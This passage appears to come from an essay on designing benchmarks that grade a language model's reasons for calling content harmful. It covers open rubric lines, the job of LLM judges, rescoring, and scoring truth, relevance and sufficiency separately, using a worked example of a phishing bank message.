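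Similarly, more specific prompts helped language models when Park and colleagues gave them the task. The models caught 31% of missing steps when asked a general question and 79% when the prompt described the types of error, while false alarms stayed at 20%. A prompt aimed at omissions caught 90% but raised false alarms to 50%. The researchers didn't test whether more specific questions would also help people.

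### Rubrics with room for new reasons

The rubrics in *MoReBench* list only considerations that an expert thought of. Designers could add an open line that gives credit for any other sound reason. Suppose the person who wrote the rubric for the bank message forgot about the customer's age:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that the message is fraud | +2 |
| Says that it steals credentials | +2 |
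| Gives any other sound ground | +1 |
| Gives a false ground | −2 each |

The model that named exploitation now gets a point instead of nothing. But the answer with the invented threat scores highest, at 2 + 2 + 1 − 2 = 3. It would score below "fraud" only if the penalty were more than 3 points. The right penalty depends on what people will do with the answer. A designer who doesn't care about completeness could also give full marks for the first sound ground and nothing for the rest, which would remove the incentive to list everything.

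The open line also changes the judge's job. A judge that compares an answer with a list only has to find a match. To credit an unlisted ground, it must read the original request and decide whether the ground is true and whether it matters. A judge that is too lenient will give models points for generic remarks about respecting everyone affected, while one as strict as the models with the omission prompt will reject many sound ideas.

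One safeguard is to have people check the new reasons the judge credits, add the good ones to the rubric, and score every model again. Without rescoring, a model tested in March and one tested in June could get different marks for the same answer.

### Separate marks for truth, relevance and support

A single mark for a reason mixes up at least three questions: whether the reason is true of the request, whether it would count towards harm, and whether it is enough to justify the verdict.

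The only problem with the invented threat is that it isn't true, since a threat of violence would certainly matter if the message contained one. "The message is in English" is true but irrelevant. "It uses the bank's name without permission" is true and arguably relevant, but few people would call the message harmful for that alone. A developer would need to fix a different fault in each case, and a combined score would not show which one.

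Annotators already answered the questions about truth and relevance in the procedure for finding real conflicts. Article 17 of the DSA separates them in a similar way by requiring a platform to state the facts, name the rule and explain why the content breaks it. The European Commission's form has a field for each of these but none for whether the ground is sufficient, presumably because breaking one rule is usually enough.

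Raters will agree more on some of these questions than on others. Anyone can check whether the message contains a threat by reading it. Whether exploitation is enough by itself depends on values, so the table marks that answer "disputed". A benchmark can reasonably keep a gold answer for truth and report the spread of opinion on the other two.

This method takes the most work because raters make three judgments for every ground in every answer. Separate votes on the three questions can also run into the doctrinal paradox. Truth, relevance and support could each win by two votes to one for the objection about the bank's name, even if no rater said yes to all three. A project can avoid this by counting a rater in favor of a ground only if that rater said yes to all three questions.
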